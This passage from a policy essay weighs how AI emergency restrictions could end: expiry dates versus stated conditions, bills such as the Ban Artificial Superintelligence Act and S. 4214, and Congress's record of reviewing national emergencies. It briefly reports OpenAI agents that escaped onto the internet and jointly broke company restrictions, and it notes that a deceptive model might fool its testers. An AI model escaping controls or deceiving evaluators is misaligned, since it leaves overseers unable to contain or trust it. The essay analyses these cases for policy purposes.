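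In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), a case about rent controls in Washington after the First World War, the Supreme Court accepted that an emergency law can stop being valid when the emergency ends. It sent the case back to a lower court to establish whether the housing shortage had continued. Judges can examine rents and vacancies fairly easily, but they would probably be far more reluctant to decide that a classified AI danger was over.

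Posner and Vermeule expect courts to defer to the executive during a crisis and to assert themselves as it fades. The Supreme Court avoided ruling on counter-terrorism policy until 2004, then ruled against the Bush administration in 2006 and 2008, when the sense of threat had weakened and the president had lost credibility. Even then, it gave detainees more legal process but did not order anyone's release. H.R. 9917 would bar challenges after 60 days, when, on this account, courts may still be at their most deferential.

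Posner does see a role for courts, though many readers took *The Executive Unbound*, his later book with Vermeule, to mean that presidents have unlimited power and should have it. In a later post, *The Executive Unbound, Trump ed*, he pointed to an article in which he and two colleagues argued that a court might block Trump's border wall if Trump could not show that it passed a cost-benefit analysis. An AI shutdown would be harder to justify under that test as the danger shrank and the losses to the company and its customers grew. But a court could take those changes into account only if the law let the company return with new evidence, perhaps every 60 days while the order lasted.

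### Would officials give up the power?

Officials rarely give up power unless forced to, and nobody could easily force the secretary to lift one of these orders. The secretary has a reason to keep an order too long, because lifting it too early may bring blame for a disaster, while keeping it mostly harms one company and its customers. The secretary could also use an order with no end date to pressure a company over something else. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, told Reason for *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency.

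In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), Posner and Vermeule questioned the common claim that emergency powers only ever grow. In *The Executive Unbound*, they argued that leaders who ignore public opinion lose office. Elections can end emergencies, as when Biden ended the border emergency on the day he replaced Trump. Presidents have also left many of their emergency powers unused. Gene Healy told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that nearly 70 per cent of these had never been triggered, according to the Brennan Center's research.

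Voters might watch an AI emergency more closely than they watch sanctions. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Under H.R. 9917, users would usually learn of an order because the company would have to notify them. But they might not learn whether the order was still necessary, because the bill exempts nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws.

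Elections are also infrequent. If the secretary issued an order in March 2027, the next president would not take office until January 2029, almost two years later. A new president may keep an old emergency, as three of Bush's successors did with his declaration of 2001. According to a review of *The Executive Unbound* from the Mises Institute, a libertarian organisation, a president who sincerely wants to serve the public may still be badly wrong about how to do so, and testing a leader's sincerity would not reveal the mistake.

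Past restraint may not last either. Goitein, who wants Congress to have more control, agrees that presidents rarely abused these powers, other than those in IEEPA, before 2019. But her *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025) describes Trump's use of them as unprecedented. Healy likewise told the senators that the old norms had eroded under the last two administrations.

Financial pressure on the secretary would be more immediate. A system that only just met the bill's revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day, so its owner would have good reason to prove it safe and lobby for its return. Business customers who depended on it would probably lobby too. This pressure could well end some unnecessary orders within weeks. But it would depend on how profitable the system was, and a profitable system can still be dangerous. Competitors might also lobby to keep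 it switched off.

Congress could limit these problems without setting a deadline by defining the power more carefully at the start. An essay in Law & Liberty, an online magazine, argues that legislators write looser laws when they expect to be able to veto what the executive does with them. Congress could draft H.R. 9917 more carefully to require a continuing risk as well as a past incident, and to oblige the secretary to lift an order once that risk had ended. The secretary would still decide, but a company could ask a court to enforce the duty.

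## The case for ending an AI emergency on stated conditions

A court can enforce a duty to end an order once the risk has passed, but only if the law defines when that has happened. If orders ended on stated conditions, Congress would write that definition in advance. The restriction would then last as long as the danger does, whether that is nine days or two years.

The main argument for ending an emergency on stated conditions is that a date has no connection to the danger. In March 2023 more than 1,000 business leaders and researchers signed an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A pause of exactly six months would have let every laboratory start again that autumn. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office recounts in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*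 (2026) that in July 2026 more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions. The pause might have produced useful safety research, but its end would not have shown that anyone knew how to control such agents.

A condition also gives the company a reason to fix the problem instead of waiting for the order to expire. The company cannot restart until it repairs its model, and if it does so on day five, it can restart within days.

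AI companies have made promises of this kind. According to Sanders's office, Meta said in 2025 that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology outgrew their ability to run it safely and safeguards were not in place. But under a voluntary promise, the company decides whether it has met its own condition, so a law would have to give that decision to someone else.

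### Three kinds of condition

A law could end an AI emergency when the incident is contained, when the developer has shown that the system is safe, or when ordinary law and a working regulator have taken over.

An incident is contained when the harmful activity has stopped and cannot resume from the same source. Engineers might have to shut down runaway agents, replace stolen passwords and delete every copy of a model. Officials could check much of this from computer logs, but they should be wary of early assurances. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach. Containment also doesn't fix the cause, so the same agents might escape again if the company restarted them in the same test. And if someone has published a model's weights, officials may never be able to confirm that every copy is gone.

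Showing that a system is safe usually means presenting a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A model might be safe enough to summarise hospital records but not to act on its own with open internet access, so officials could allow the first use months before the second. Someone independent of the developer would have to judge the case, which is possible only if safety can be measured well enough.

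The third condition is that ordinary law has taken over, meaning that Congress has passed permanent rules and a regulator is ready to enforce them. This condition can be met even if the danger has not shrunk. A developer can do little to bring it about. A company could prove its model safe in May and still have to wait until the following February for the regulator to open.

A law that combines these conditions has to specify whether meeting one is enough to end the emergency. If it requires all three, the emergency lasts until the last one is met. If it requires only one, officials might have to release a model as soon as the incident is contained, even if the model's fault remains.

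### What would end each restriction

People have drafted such conditions for AI in two bills and a public statement. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced on 23 September 2026, combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, would stop companies from building AI data centres and restrict exports of computing hardware. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

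| Restriction | What lifts it | Who decides | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Act: pause on advanced AI | A new department is running and has set rules and review processes | Sponsors' one-page summary names nobody | Pause continues |
| Ban Act: ban on superintelligence | No condition; the ban is permanent | Congress, if it ever repeals the ban | Ban continues |
| S. 4214: moratorium on data centres | New laws on AI safety, workers and data centres, one of which ends the moratorium | Congress and the president | Moratorium continues |
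| S. 4214: limits on hardware exports | The receiving country has comparable laws | Presumably the commerce secretary | Limits continue |
| Statement: prohibition on superintelligence | Not before scientific consensus and public support | Nobody named | Prohibition continues |

In every row, the restriction stays in force if nobody acts, which is the reverse of automatic expiry.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

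The pause would start at once and cover systems trained on 10²⁵ or more computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, writes that the pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, word this slightly differently in their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which says the regulator must be "up and running" and have established both rules and processes for reviewing models.

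This is a condition of the third kind, and no developer would have to prove a model safe for the pause to end. That proof would come later, under much stricter rules than developers face now. Companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). They would also need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

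The difference between "fully staffed" and "up and running" could decide how long the pause lasts. A large department nearly always has vacancies, so read literally, it might never be fully staffed, even though it could be up and running with half its posts empty.

Developers would need to know the exact date the pause ended, because some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. If a company resumed training when the department opened, prosecutors might argue that the pause was still in force because the department had opened without enough inspectors. A published certificate would settle the matter, but Sanders and Casar do not say in their one-page summary who would issue one.

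If the department certified its own readiness, the president would have a lot of influence over when the pause ended, because the president would nominate the department's head. Donald Trump said the day before the bill's introduction that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A president with that view could fill the department's posts quickly and have it publish short, permissive rules, which might still count as clear, while one who wanted the pause to last could leave the posts vacant. Either way, the condition would work much like leaving the decision to the president. The bill would create a board of independent experts to advise the department, and Congress could reduce the problem by asking that board to certify that the rules and review processes were ready.

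The permanent ban has no exit, so a lot depends on which systems it covers. The one-page summary that accompanied the announcement on 3 September defined superintelligence to include any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reports that the bill introduced three weeks later covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity. A model that only matched human performance would have been permanently banned under the first version, but under the second it could presumably go through the department's approval process after the pause.

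The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might win approval by showing that a capability was gone. This would add a safety condition for individual models, but one that would be especially hard to meet for deception, because a model that can deceive people might also deceive its testers.

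### The Data Center Moratorium Act

S. 4214, which Sanders introduced on 25 March 2026, would stop companies from building new AI data centres or upgrading old ones. Existing data centres could keep running, and developers could keep training models in them. The sponsors argue that a temporary ban would give the government time to create strong safeguards, according to the Guardian's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.

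Their announcement described the end point as "strong national safeguards", but the bill is far more detailed. Under section 3(b) of S. 4214, Congress would have to enact one or more laws that ensure three things:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families' health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
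- Workers share in the economic gains from AI and robotics, including through policies to prevent job losses.
- New data centres do not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They also have to create union jobs, and the affected communities can reject them.

One of these laws must also expressly end the moratorium. Congress therefore certifies that the conditions have been met, and courts and agencies do not have to judge whether a law really "ensures" that AI does not threaten humanity's future.

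But the same clause makes the other conditions close to advisory. Congress could enact every safeguard on the list, and the moratorium would still continue unless Congress also included a sentence ending it. Congress could also repeal the moratorium without enacting any safeguards, because one Congress cannot bind the next. No real-world development would require the moratorium to end, so strictly speaking S. 4214 has no exit criterion.

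The moratorium would also be hard to end. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so 41 senators could keep it in force even if the president and everyone else in Congress wanted to lift it.

Some of the conditions in S. 4214, such as union jobs and lower electricity bills, may be worthwhile but have little to do with dangerous AI. S. 4214 is not an emergency law, but if Congress copied its structure for one, a dispute about electricity prices could keep the restrictions in place long after the danger had passed.

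The bill's reporting rules have a similar weakness. Every quarter the energy secretary would have to publish eleven kinds of information about each data centre, including its water use, noise and wages. None of them concerns how AI models behave, so Congress would learn almost nothing about whether the models were safe.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, signed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among others, wants a ban on developing superintelligence that is "not lifted before" two conditions are met. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support building it. S. 4214 quotes the statement in its findings.

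The words "not lifted before" would allow a government to keep the prohibition even after both conditions were met, for example because it thought the benefits too small. A law with a true exit criterion would have to require the government to lift the prohibition once they were met.

Scientists would also have to agree before anyone built the system. Regulators normally test a finished product, such as an aircraft, before it carries passengers. But building a superintelligence may itself be the dangerous step, so the evidence would have to come from theory and experiments on weaker systems. This standard is very demanding, but a weaker one would be hard to defend if a mistake could not be undone.

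A law that depends on a consensus has to say who decides whether one exists, although a public statement can leave that open. Congress might ask a scientific academy to judge the science and then hold its own vote as a test of public support. It would still have to decide how much agreement was enough. Most people would probably not call a project safe if 80 per cent of experts thought it was and 20 per cent expected it to end in catastrophe.

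Choosing the experts would also be difficult. Scientists at AI companies know the most about the newest systems, but their employers stand to gain from building them. Even so, a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind both publicly supported the Ban Act, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The engineer, Swante Scholz, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is closer to the Statement's position than to a permanent ban.

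### Conditions that depend on other countries

Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. S. 4214 quotes Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, and cites similar remarks by Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind.

A pause on those terms would also end if a rival country resumed. This would keep American companies from losing ground, but it would not make their models any safer. If the danger is that models escape their developers' control, a second country taking the same risk makes things worse. Someone would also have to verify that the rival had resumed, and companies eager to restart would have an incentive to believe it had.

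S. 4214 uses trade to press other countries to adopt similar rules. The commerce secretary would have to prohibit exports of chips, computers and related equipment for large-scale AI to any country without laws "comparable" to those the bill requires at home. The ban would end one country at a time, as each adopted such laws. But the bill doesn't specify how similar the laws must be, so a country with strict safety tests might fail to qualify because it has no rule on union jobs at data centres.

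The export limits would not end automatically with the moratorium. If Congress lifted the moratorium without passing the safeguards, American companies could build freely at home while other countries still had to adopt those safeguards to buy the hardware.

Sanders has compared the task to the nuclear treaty between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. The Ban Act would make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence, and Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". The two governments would need inspections to end a joint pause as well as to enforce one, because neither would have much reason to trust the other's claim that its laboratories were ready.

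### AI risk as a lasting condition

An emergency is supposed to be a temporary departure from normal life. But each new frontier model may have dangerous abilities that the last one lacked, so the risk could last as long as companies keep building new models. On this view, Congress should regulate AI through ordinary law from the start.

Casar complained in September that advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck", and said that letting companies set safety rules based on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry". Food inspections have no expiry date, and people don't generally think of them as an emergency measure.

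Several proposals would regulate AI without declaring an emergency. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would provide for federal oversight of frontier AI development and deployment. The U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would give the energy secretary 90 days from enactment to set up its seven-year testing programme.

Ordinary law lets legislators hold hearings before they vote, lets companies plan around stable rules, and lets officials keep enforcing those rules without claiming that a crisis is continuing. But it takes time to pass, and a law passed next year cannot stop a model that is breaking into computers today. Even with a permanent regulator in place, someone would need the power to shut a system down within hours, just as food inspectors need to be able to close a kitchen.

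The Ban Act would pause development until the regulator is ready. This could work if Congress funds the department promptly, though some emergencies have lasted longer than the laws meant to replace them. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for confronting the problem but withheld his endorsement, saying that "a more measured approach is necessary".

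If AI risk is lasting, "the danger from AI has passed" would be a poor exit criterion because it might never be true. A usable criterion would have to refer to something narrower, such as a particular flaw in a particular model, or to whether the regulator is ready to handle the danger from then on.

### When nobody can meet the condition

Critics can fairly object that an impossible condition makes a temporary measure permanent. Legislators might vote for a pause because they expect it to end, then find that its conditions, such as a fully staffed department or agreement among a panel of scientists, are never met. Companies would have no way to get the pause lifted, and the public would lose the benefits the paused systems could have offered, including the "medical breakthroughs" that Casar himself hopes for.

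The objection is strongest when meeting the condition depends on the government. If Congress refused to fund the new department, even a developer with an excellent safety case would remain under the pause. The government would also have little reason to hurry, since the developer would bear most of the cost of delay.

Supporters can reply that the law should halt an AI system indefinitely if nobody has shown it to be safe. Governments treat new medicines this way. A company that cannot show that its drug works may not sell it just because six months have passed, and few people consider this an abuse of emergency powers. S. 4214 applies the phrase used for medicines, "safe and effective", to AI products.

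This reply is convincing for superintelligence, where an error could be irreversible and nobody yet depends on it, but less so for a model that hospitals already use, because keeping it switched off can also harm people. The reply also does not justify calling a measure temporary when its drafters expect it to last forever. The Ban Act is fairly clear on this point, calling its ban on superintelligence permanent and its pause on other advanced systems temporary.

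The comparison with medicines also has limits, because a drug company can submit its evidence to a regulator whose job is to rule on it. Neither S. 4214 nor the Statement lets a developer apply for release. An AI law could require the regulator to answer each application by a deadline, with reasons that a court could review, and keep the restriction in force until the regulator approved the application. The regulator could then refuse a superintelligence project every year for decades, while still having to decide on an application from a hospital's supplier within 30 days.

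## Does Congress review emergencies when the law requires it?

Since 1976 the law has required Congress to review each national emergency every six months. Elizabeth Goitein told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs in 2024 that both houses ignored this duty for more than 40 years. Votes have become more common since 2019, mostly on emergencies that one party already opposed. Congress has still ended only one emergency, the one declared over COVID-19, in 2023.

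### The problem Congress tried to fix in 1976

In 1973 the Senate set up a special committee to examine old emergencies. It found four still in force, as Becky Little recounts for History.com: Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, Harry Truman's 1950 emergency over the Korean War, and two declared by Richard Nixon. The fighting in Korea had stopped in 1953, and one of Nixon's emergencies concerned a postal strike in March 1970 that lasted about a week. The committee listed roughly 470 provisions of federal law that gave the government extra powers in an emergency.

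Earlier emergencies could continue without anyone acting to renew them, so the National Emergencies Act introduced yearly renewals and reviews every six months. The House passed its version of the bill by 388 votes to 5.

### Why a majority is no longer enough

Congress lost its original power to end an emergency by simple majority because of a case about a student visa. Jagdish Rai Chadha had stayed in the United States after his visa expired, and an immigration judge allowed him to remain. The House then voted to reverse that decision, under a law that let either house veto such rulings.

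In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the House could not do this on its own. The same reasoning applied to the concurrent resolutions in the National Emergencies Act, which also bypassed the president.

According to a note in the U.S. Code, Congress amended the Act in August 1985 so that ending an emergency takes a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Congress could instead have made emergencies expire unless it approved them. Satya Thallam told the Senate committee that he thought the people who wrote the Act would choose automatic expiry if they faced the problem today.

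### How many emergencies have ended, and how

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations through late June 2026. The following totals come from its notes on each declaration.

| Status in June 2026 | Declarations |
|---|---|
| President ended it | 32 |
| Lapsed without renewal | 5 |
| Congress ended it | 1 |
| In force: renewed, or less than a year old | 47 |
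| Unclear: more than a year old, with no recorded renewal or ending | 6 |

The figure of 32 overstates how willing presidents are to give up emergencies. In four of those cases, the order that ended the emergency also declared its replacement. Trump has since declared new emergencies on the subjects of two others, the southern border and the International Criminal Court.

The six unclear cases include three emergencies that Trump declared on 1 February 2025 to impose tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. A renewal notice for a related emergency may cover some of the six. Even so, members of Congress can hardly review an emergency properly if they cannot easily find out whether it is still in force.

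Of the 47 emergencies clearly in force, 24 were more than ten years old and 12 were more than twenty. The median age was about 11 years. A five-year cap like the one in H.R. 3908 would have ended 34 of them if it had also covered sanctions.

Presidents are also declaring emergencies more often. Between January 1981 and January 2025, they declared about seven per four-year term, according to an analysis of Brennan Center data in The Spokesman-Review. Trump declared eleven in the first 17 months of his second term, and the August 2026 order on the electricity grid added another. In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (2026) quotes Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies", and argues that both Congress and the courts must restrain Trump's use of them.

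A president can also widen an old emergency instead of declaring a new one. The Brennan Center lists five orders that amended a 2015 emergency over cyberattacks, including Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump later revoked. Congress's six-month reviews run from the original declaration, so a major new use of an old emergency does not trigger its own review. An AI emergency law would need to set a new review deadline whenever officials add a new kind of order.

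### The Iran emergency

Jimmy Carter declared the oldest emergency on the Brennan Center's list on 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. He used it to freeze Iranian government property. Iran released the hostages 14 months later, but presidents of both parties kept renewing the emergency. The latest renewal on the list, dated 5 November 2025, extended it to 14 November 2026. By the emergency's 46th anniversary, each house of Congress should have considered ending it 92 times.

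The emergency still serves a purpose. Presidents have usually justified renewing it by pointing out that relations with Iran are not normal and that the two countries are still carrying out the agreements that freed the hostages. Those agreements sent disputes over money and property to a tribunal in The Hague. These are reasonable grounds for a law, but they could remain true for decades and have little to do with the sudden crisis of 1979.

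Ending the 1979 emergency would not remove all the sanctions on Iran either, because many depend on a separate emergency that Bill Clinton declared in 1995 and Trump renewed in March 2026. Congress could probably preserve the old property arrangements in a short permanent law and let the 1979 emergency end. It has not done so, perhaps because renewal causes little trouble for anyone, while a new law would take time and provoke an argument about Iran.

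### Reviews before 2019

Congress could ignore its reviews because nothing happened when it missed one. After Ronald Reagan declared an emergency and banned trade with Nicaragua in 1985, opponents of the ban argued in court that the emergency had lapsed because Congress had not considered ending it within six months. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in *Beacon Products v. Reagan* (1987), holding that the review gives opponents a chance to force a vote but does not require supporters to win one.

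Opponents rarely used that chance, but George Miller, a Democratic representative from California, did. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, George W. Bush declared an emergency and suspended a rule that contractors on federal building projects must pay local prevailing wages. Miller introduced a resolution to end the emergency, and Bush ended it himself after eight weeks, before the House could vote. The approaching vote probably influenced him, though some Republicans had also asked him to change his mind.

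This is a small example, but it shows that a review can work without a successful resolution. A president may drop an unpopular measure rather than make members of his own party defend it, but only if he believes a vote will take place.

### The votes from 2019 to 2026

Neither house held a recorded vote on ending a national emergency until February 2019, after Trump declared one to pay for the border wall. The table shows the votes on the border, energy and tariff emergencies up to February 2026.

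| Date | Emergency | Chamber | Votes to end it | Votes to keep it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February 2019 | Border | House | 245 | 182 | Passed |
| 14 March 2019 | Border | Senate | 59 | 41 | Passed; Trump vetoed it |
| 26 March 2019 | Border (veto override) | House | 248 | 181 | Failed, 38 votes short |
| 25 September 2019 | Border | Senate | 54 | 41 | Passed |
| 27 September 2019 | Border | House | 236 | 174 | Passed; Trump vetoed it |
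| 17 October 2019 | Border (veto override) | Senate | 53 | 36 | Failed, 7 votes short |
| 26 February 2025 | Energy | Senate | 47 | 52 | Failed |
| 2 April 2025 | Canada tariffs | Senate | 51 | 48 | Passed |
| 30 April 2025 | Trade deficit tariffs | Senate | 49 | 49 | Failed |
| 28 October 2025 | Brazil tariffs | Senate | 52 | 48 | Passed |
| 29 October 2025 | Canada tariffs | Senate | 50 | 46 | Passed |
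| 30 October 2025 | Trade deficit tariffs | Senate | 51 | 47 | Passed |
| 11 February 2026 | Canada tariffs | House | 219 | 211 | Passed |

Under the original 1976 rules, the border emergency would have ended on 14 March 2019, after 27 days. Twelve Republican senators voted for the resolution to end it, including Rand Paul, who told the 2024 hearing that Trump's use of the powers was an abuse. The amended rules allowed Trump to veto the resolution, which he did the next day, and he continued moving money to the wall.

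By contrast, the Senate voted to keep the energy emergency that Trump had declared on his first day back in office. Senate Democrats forced the vote in February 2025, five weeks after the declaration, so the Senate did review this emergency and consent to it. But the senators could not have judged the five decisions Trump made in April 2026 to expand the emergency. He made them under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government support industries it considers vital to national defence.

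Tariffs split the president's party more than energy did. A few Republican senators joined the Democrats on each tariff vote, though the April vote on the trade deficit failed on a tie with two senators absent. By the end of October the Senate had voted to end all three tariff emergencies in the table. Those votes could not end an emergency unless the House also acted, and for most of 2025 the House had made sure it did not have to act.

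### How the House stopped the clock

A termination resolution normally gets a vote even if the majority's leaders dislike it, because a committee has only 15 calendar days to report it. In March 2025, House Republicans added a provision to the rule for debating a spending bill. It said that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days for resolutions on the emergencies of 1 February, so the 15-day deadline could not arrive during that session.

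In April the House adopted a similar rule, lasting until 30 September, for the emergency over the trade deficit. In September it extended the rule to 31 January 2026. Republican leaders tried to extend it again on 10 February, to the end of July, but three Republicans voted with the Democrats and it failed by 214 votes to 217. The next day the House voted to end the emergency behind the Canada tariffs.

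The manoeuvre was lawful because the Act treats these deadlines as internal rules of each house. A future Congress could do the same with the review deadlines in an AI emergency law.

Automatic expiry would be harder to defeat in this way, because one chamber acting alone cannot change the date on which a legal power ends, even though it can rewrite its own timetable for considering a resolution. If House leaders froze the calendar under the ARTICLE ONE Act, they would block the vote to approve the emergency, and it would lapse.

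### What the Supreme Court decided about tariffs

The Supreme Court stopped the tariffs before Congress did. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, an educational toy maker and other businesses argued that IEEPA did not allow a president to impose tariffs. On 20 February 2026, nine days after the House vote on Canada, the Court agreed, six to three. IEEPA lets the president "regulate" imports during an emergency but does not mention tariffs, and the majority held that the power to regulate did not include a power to tax.

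Trump ended the tariffs that day but not the emergencies. On 24 March he renewed the emergency over the trade deficit for another year, according to the Brennan Center list. The Court had not decided whether the trade deficit was a real emergency or, if so, whether that emergency had ended.

The ruling prevents any president from using IEEPA to impose tariffs in any emergency unless Congress changes the law. It leaves the existing emergencies in place, along with all the other powers they make available. If Congress instead ended an emergency, the president would lose every power that depended on it, but could declare another one and use the same powers again.

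Suppose a president used IEEPA to order an AI company to delete a model. A court might rule that IEEPA does not authorize the order, and the company could keep its model. But the president could still use the same emergency to block the company's dealings with foreign customers. The court might never consider whether the model was still dangerous, so a company that wanted to end the emergency would need to bring a different kind of case.

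The tariff ruling also came more than a year after Trump declared the first of these emergencies, and importers had paid the tariffs for much of that time. Courts can be a strong check on the misuse of a power, but they are a poor substitute for a review every few months.

### The grid emergency

Trump's emergency over foreign-made grid equipment is a good test of whether Congress will now do its reviews. He had declared an earlier one in May 2020. Biden suspended that order for 90 days when he took office, and no president appears to have renewed the emergency, so it would have lapsed in May 2021.

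In the August 2026 order, the White House described the threat as even more acute than in Trump's first term. That may be true, but the country had gone more than five years without a declared emergency on the subject. Members of Congress could reasonably ask what changed in 2026 and why the administration could not seek a permanent law on grid equipment.

Congress would have plenty to examine. The energy secretary can restrict equipment that utilities installed years ago and can require them to disconnect or remove it. Before doing so, the secretary must consider the effect on reliability and whether safe replacements are available. The order sets no standard for how secure the grid would have to become for the emergency to end.

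The secretary's rules, due by 24 December 2026, would help members with some of these questions before each house's review deadline of 26 February 2027. But the first spending report required by the National Emergencies Act is not due until 27 May 2027, so members might have to decide whether to continue the emergency before they knew what it had cost.

### Neglect or consent?

The simplest explanation for this record is that Congress neglects its duty. Members skipped the reviews for four decades, and Goitein's evidence suggests that they also didn't notice, or didn't much mind, when presidents stopped sending many of the required spending reports. Congress also let the law behind export controls expire, which left presidents to use emergency powers for ordinary regulation. Six of the 91 declarations kept those controls in force.

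But Congress could also have stayed silent because its members agreed with the emergencies. Gene Healy told the Senate hearing that most of the sanctions emergencies had been fairly uncontroversial. A member who supports sanctions on Sudan has little reason to spend time voting to keep them.

The House has voted directly on whether to end emergencies at least once. In July 2023 it rejected, by large majorities, five proposals by Paul Gosar, an Arizona Republican, to end the sanctions emergencies over Congo, Iraq, Libya, Syria and Yemen. These votes are better evidence of consent than silence, but they cover only a small share of the emergencies in force.

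In 2025, House leaders changed the rules to prevent a vote on the tariffs, probably to protect their members from having to choose between the president and voters who disliked the tariffs. Consent does not explain this, since the leaders knew that the tariffs were controversial, and neither does neglect, since preventing the vote took planning and repeated votes on the rules.

The workload also matters. If all 47 emergencies from June are still in force, the grid emergency brings the total to 48, and each house must conduct 96 reviews a year, or nearly two a week. Congress could group the routine ones, but it couldn't give that many emergencies serious attention. If there were fewer, neglect would be easier to see and harder to excuse.

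A majority of Congress would probably vote for most sanctions emergencies if asked. But this is a poor defence of the review system, which is supposed to catch the few emergencies that should end. Members will not find those if they never look at the list, and Congress has reviewed emergencies mainly when a public fight drew its attention.

An AI emergency might not produce such a fight. If the president relied on classified evidence to stop a little-known company from training a model, the emergency would look more like a sanctions case. Few people would know about it, and the members of Congress who did might be unable to discuss it. If the president instead shut down a popular chatbot, millions of users would complain and members would probably demand a vote within days.

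### What the votes of 2027 could show

Republican leaders will no longer be able to stop the clock in the House once Democrats take control in January 2027. If all four emergencies remain in force, reviews are due by 20 January for Trump's energy and border emergencies, in February for the grid emergency, and by 2 April for the trade-deficit emergency.

Votes on these four emergencies would show that the new majority is willing to challenge Trump, which few people doubt. Votes on older emergencies that get little attention would better show whether Congress can review emergencies routinely. If each house held recorded votes on sanctions emergencies, including the one over Iran, and large majorities from both parties voted to keep them, the case that earlier silence meant consent would be much stronger. If members voted to end some, earlier silence on those would look like neglect. If no votes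 took place, even with the president's opponents controlling the schedule, neglect would be hard to deny.

Timing would matter as well as results. To review an emergency properly, Congress would have to vote by the deadline, after holding a hearing and receiving the spending report. If it voted only after a scandal, it would repeat the pattern since 2019. Review would be hardest when one party held both Congress and the presidency, because the majority would have to schedule votes that might embarrass its own president.

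## Do expiry dates end emergency powers?

Congress could ignore its six-monthly reviews because missing one has no effect. An expiry date should be harder to ignore, since the power ends if legislators do nothing. But legislators can vote to extend the power, and they usually have.

The longest American records are for surveillance powers that Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks. These powers did not require a declared emergency, but their expiry dates worked much as they would in an emergency law. The table compares them with emergency measures in France, Canada and Britain, and with two American opioid emergencies.

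| Power | First period | Extensions | How it ended | What became permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act, temporary provisions | About four years | Nine for the provisions that stayed temporary | Three lapsed in March 2020 | 14 of the original 16 |
| Section 702 surveillance | Four and a half years | Four up to 2024, then two stopgaps | Lapsed in June 2026, though collection continues | Nothing |
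| France, state of emergency | 12 days | Six | Ended in November 2017 | Modified versions of four powers |
| Canada, Emergencies Act | 30 days | None | Government revoked it after nine days | Financial reporting duties for crowdfunding platforms |
| UK Coronavirus Act | Two years | None for most powers | Most remaining temporary powers lapsed in March 2022 | Wider use of video in court hearings |
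| US opioid emergency | 90 days | About 30 by March 2025 | Still in force at that point | Nothing directly |
| Pennsylvania opioid emergency | 90 days | Repeated for three and a half years | Lapsed in August 2021 | Nothing directly |

### The USA PATRIOT Act

George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, six weeks after the 11 September attacks. The Senate had passed it 98 to 1 and the House 357 to 66. Sixteen of its provisions were due to expire on 31 December 2005, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *USA Patriot Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005* (2006). Liu's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (2021) suggests that Congress may have added the dates in response to worries about civil liberties.

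The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks, welcomed the approaching deadline and thought "a full and informed debate" would be healthy. After that debate, in March 2006, Congress made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent. *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* notes that it had already replaced some of the temporary provisions with permanent ones. So for most of these powers, the expiry date prompted one serious review and was then removed.

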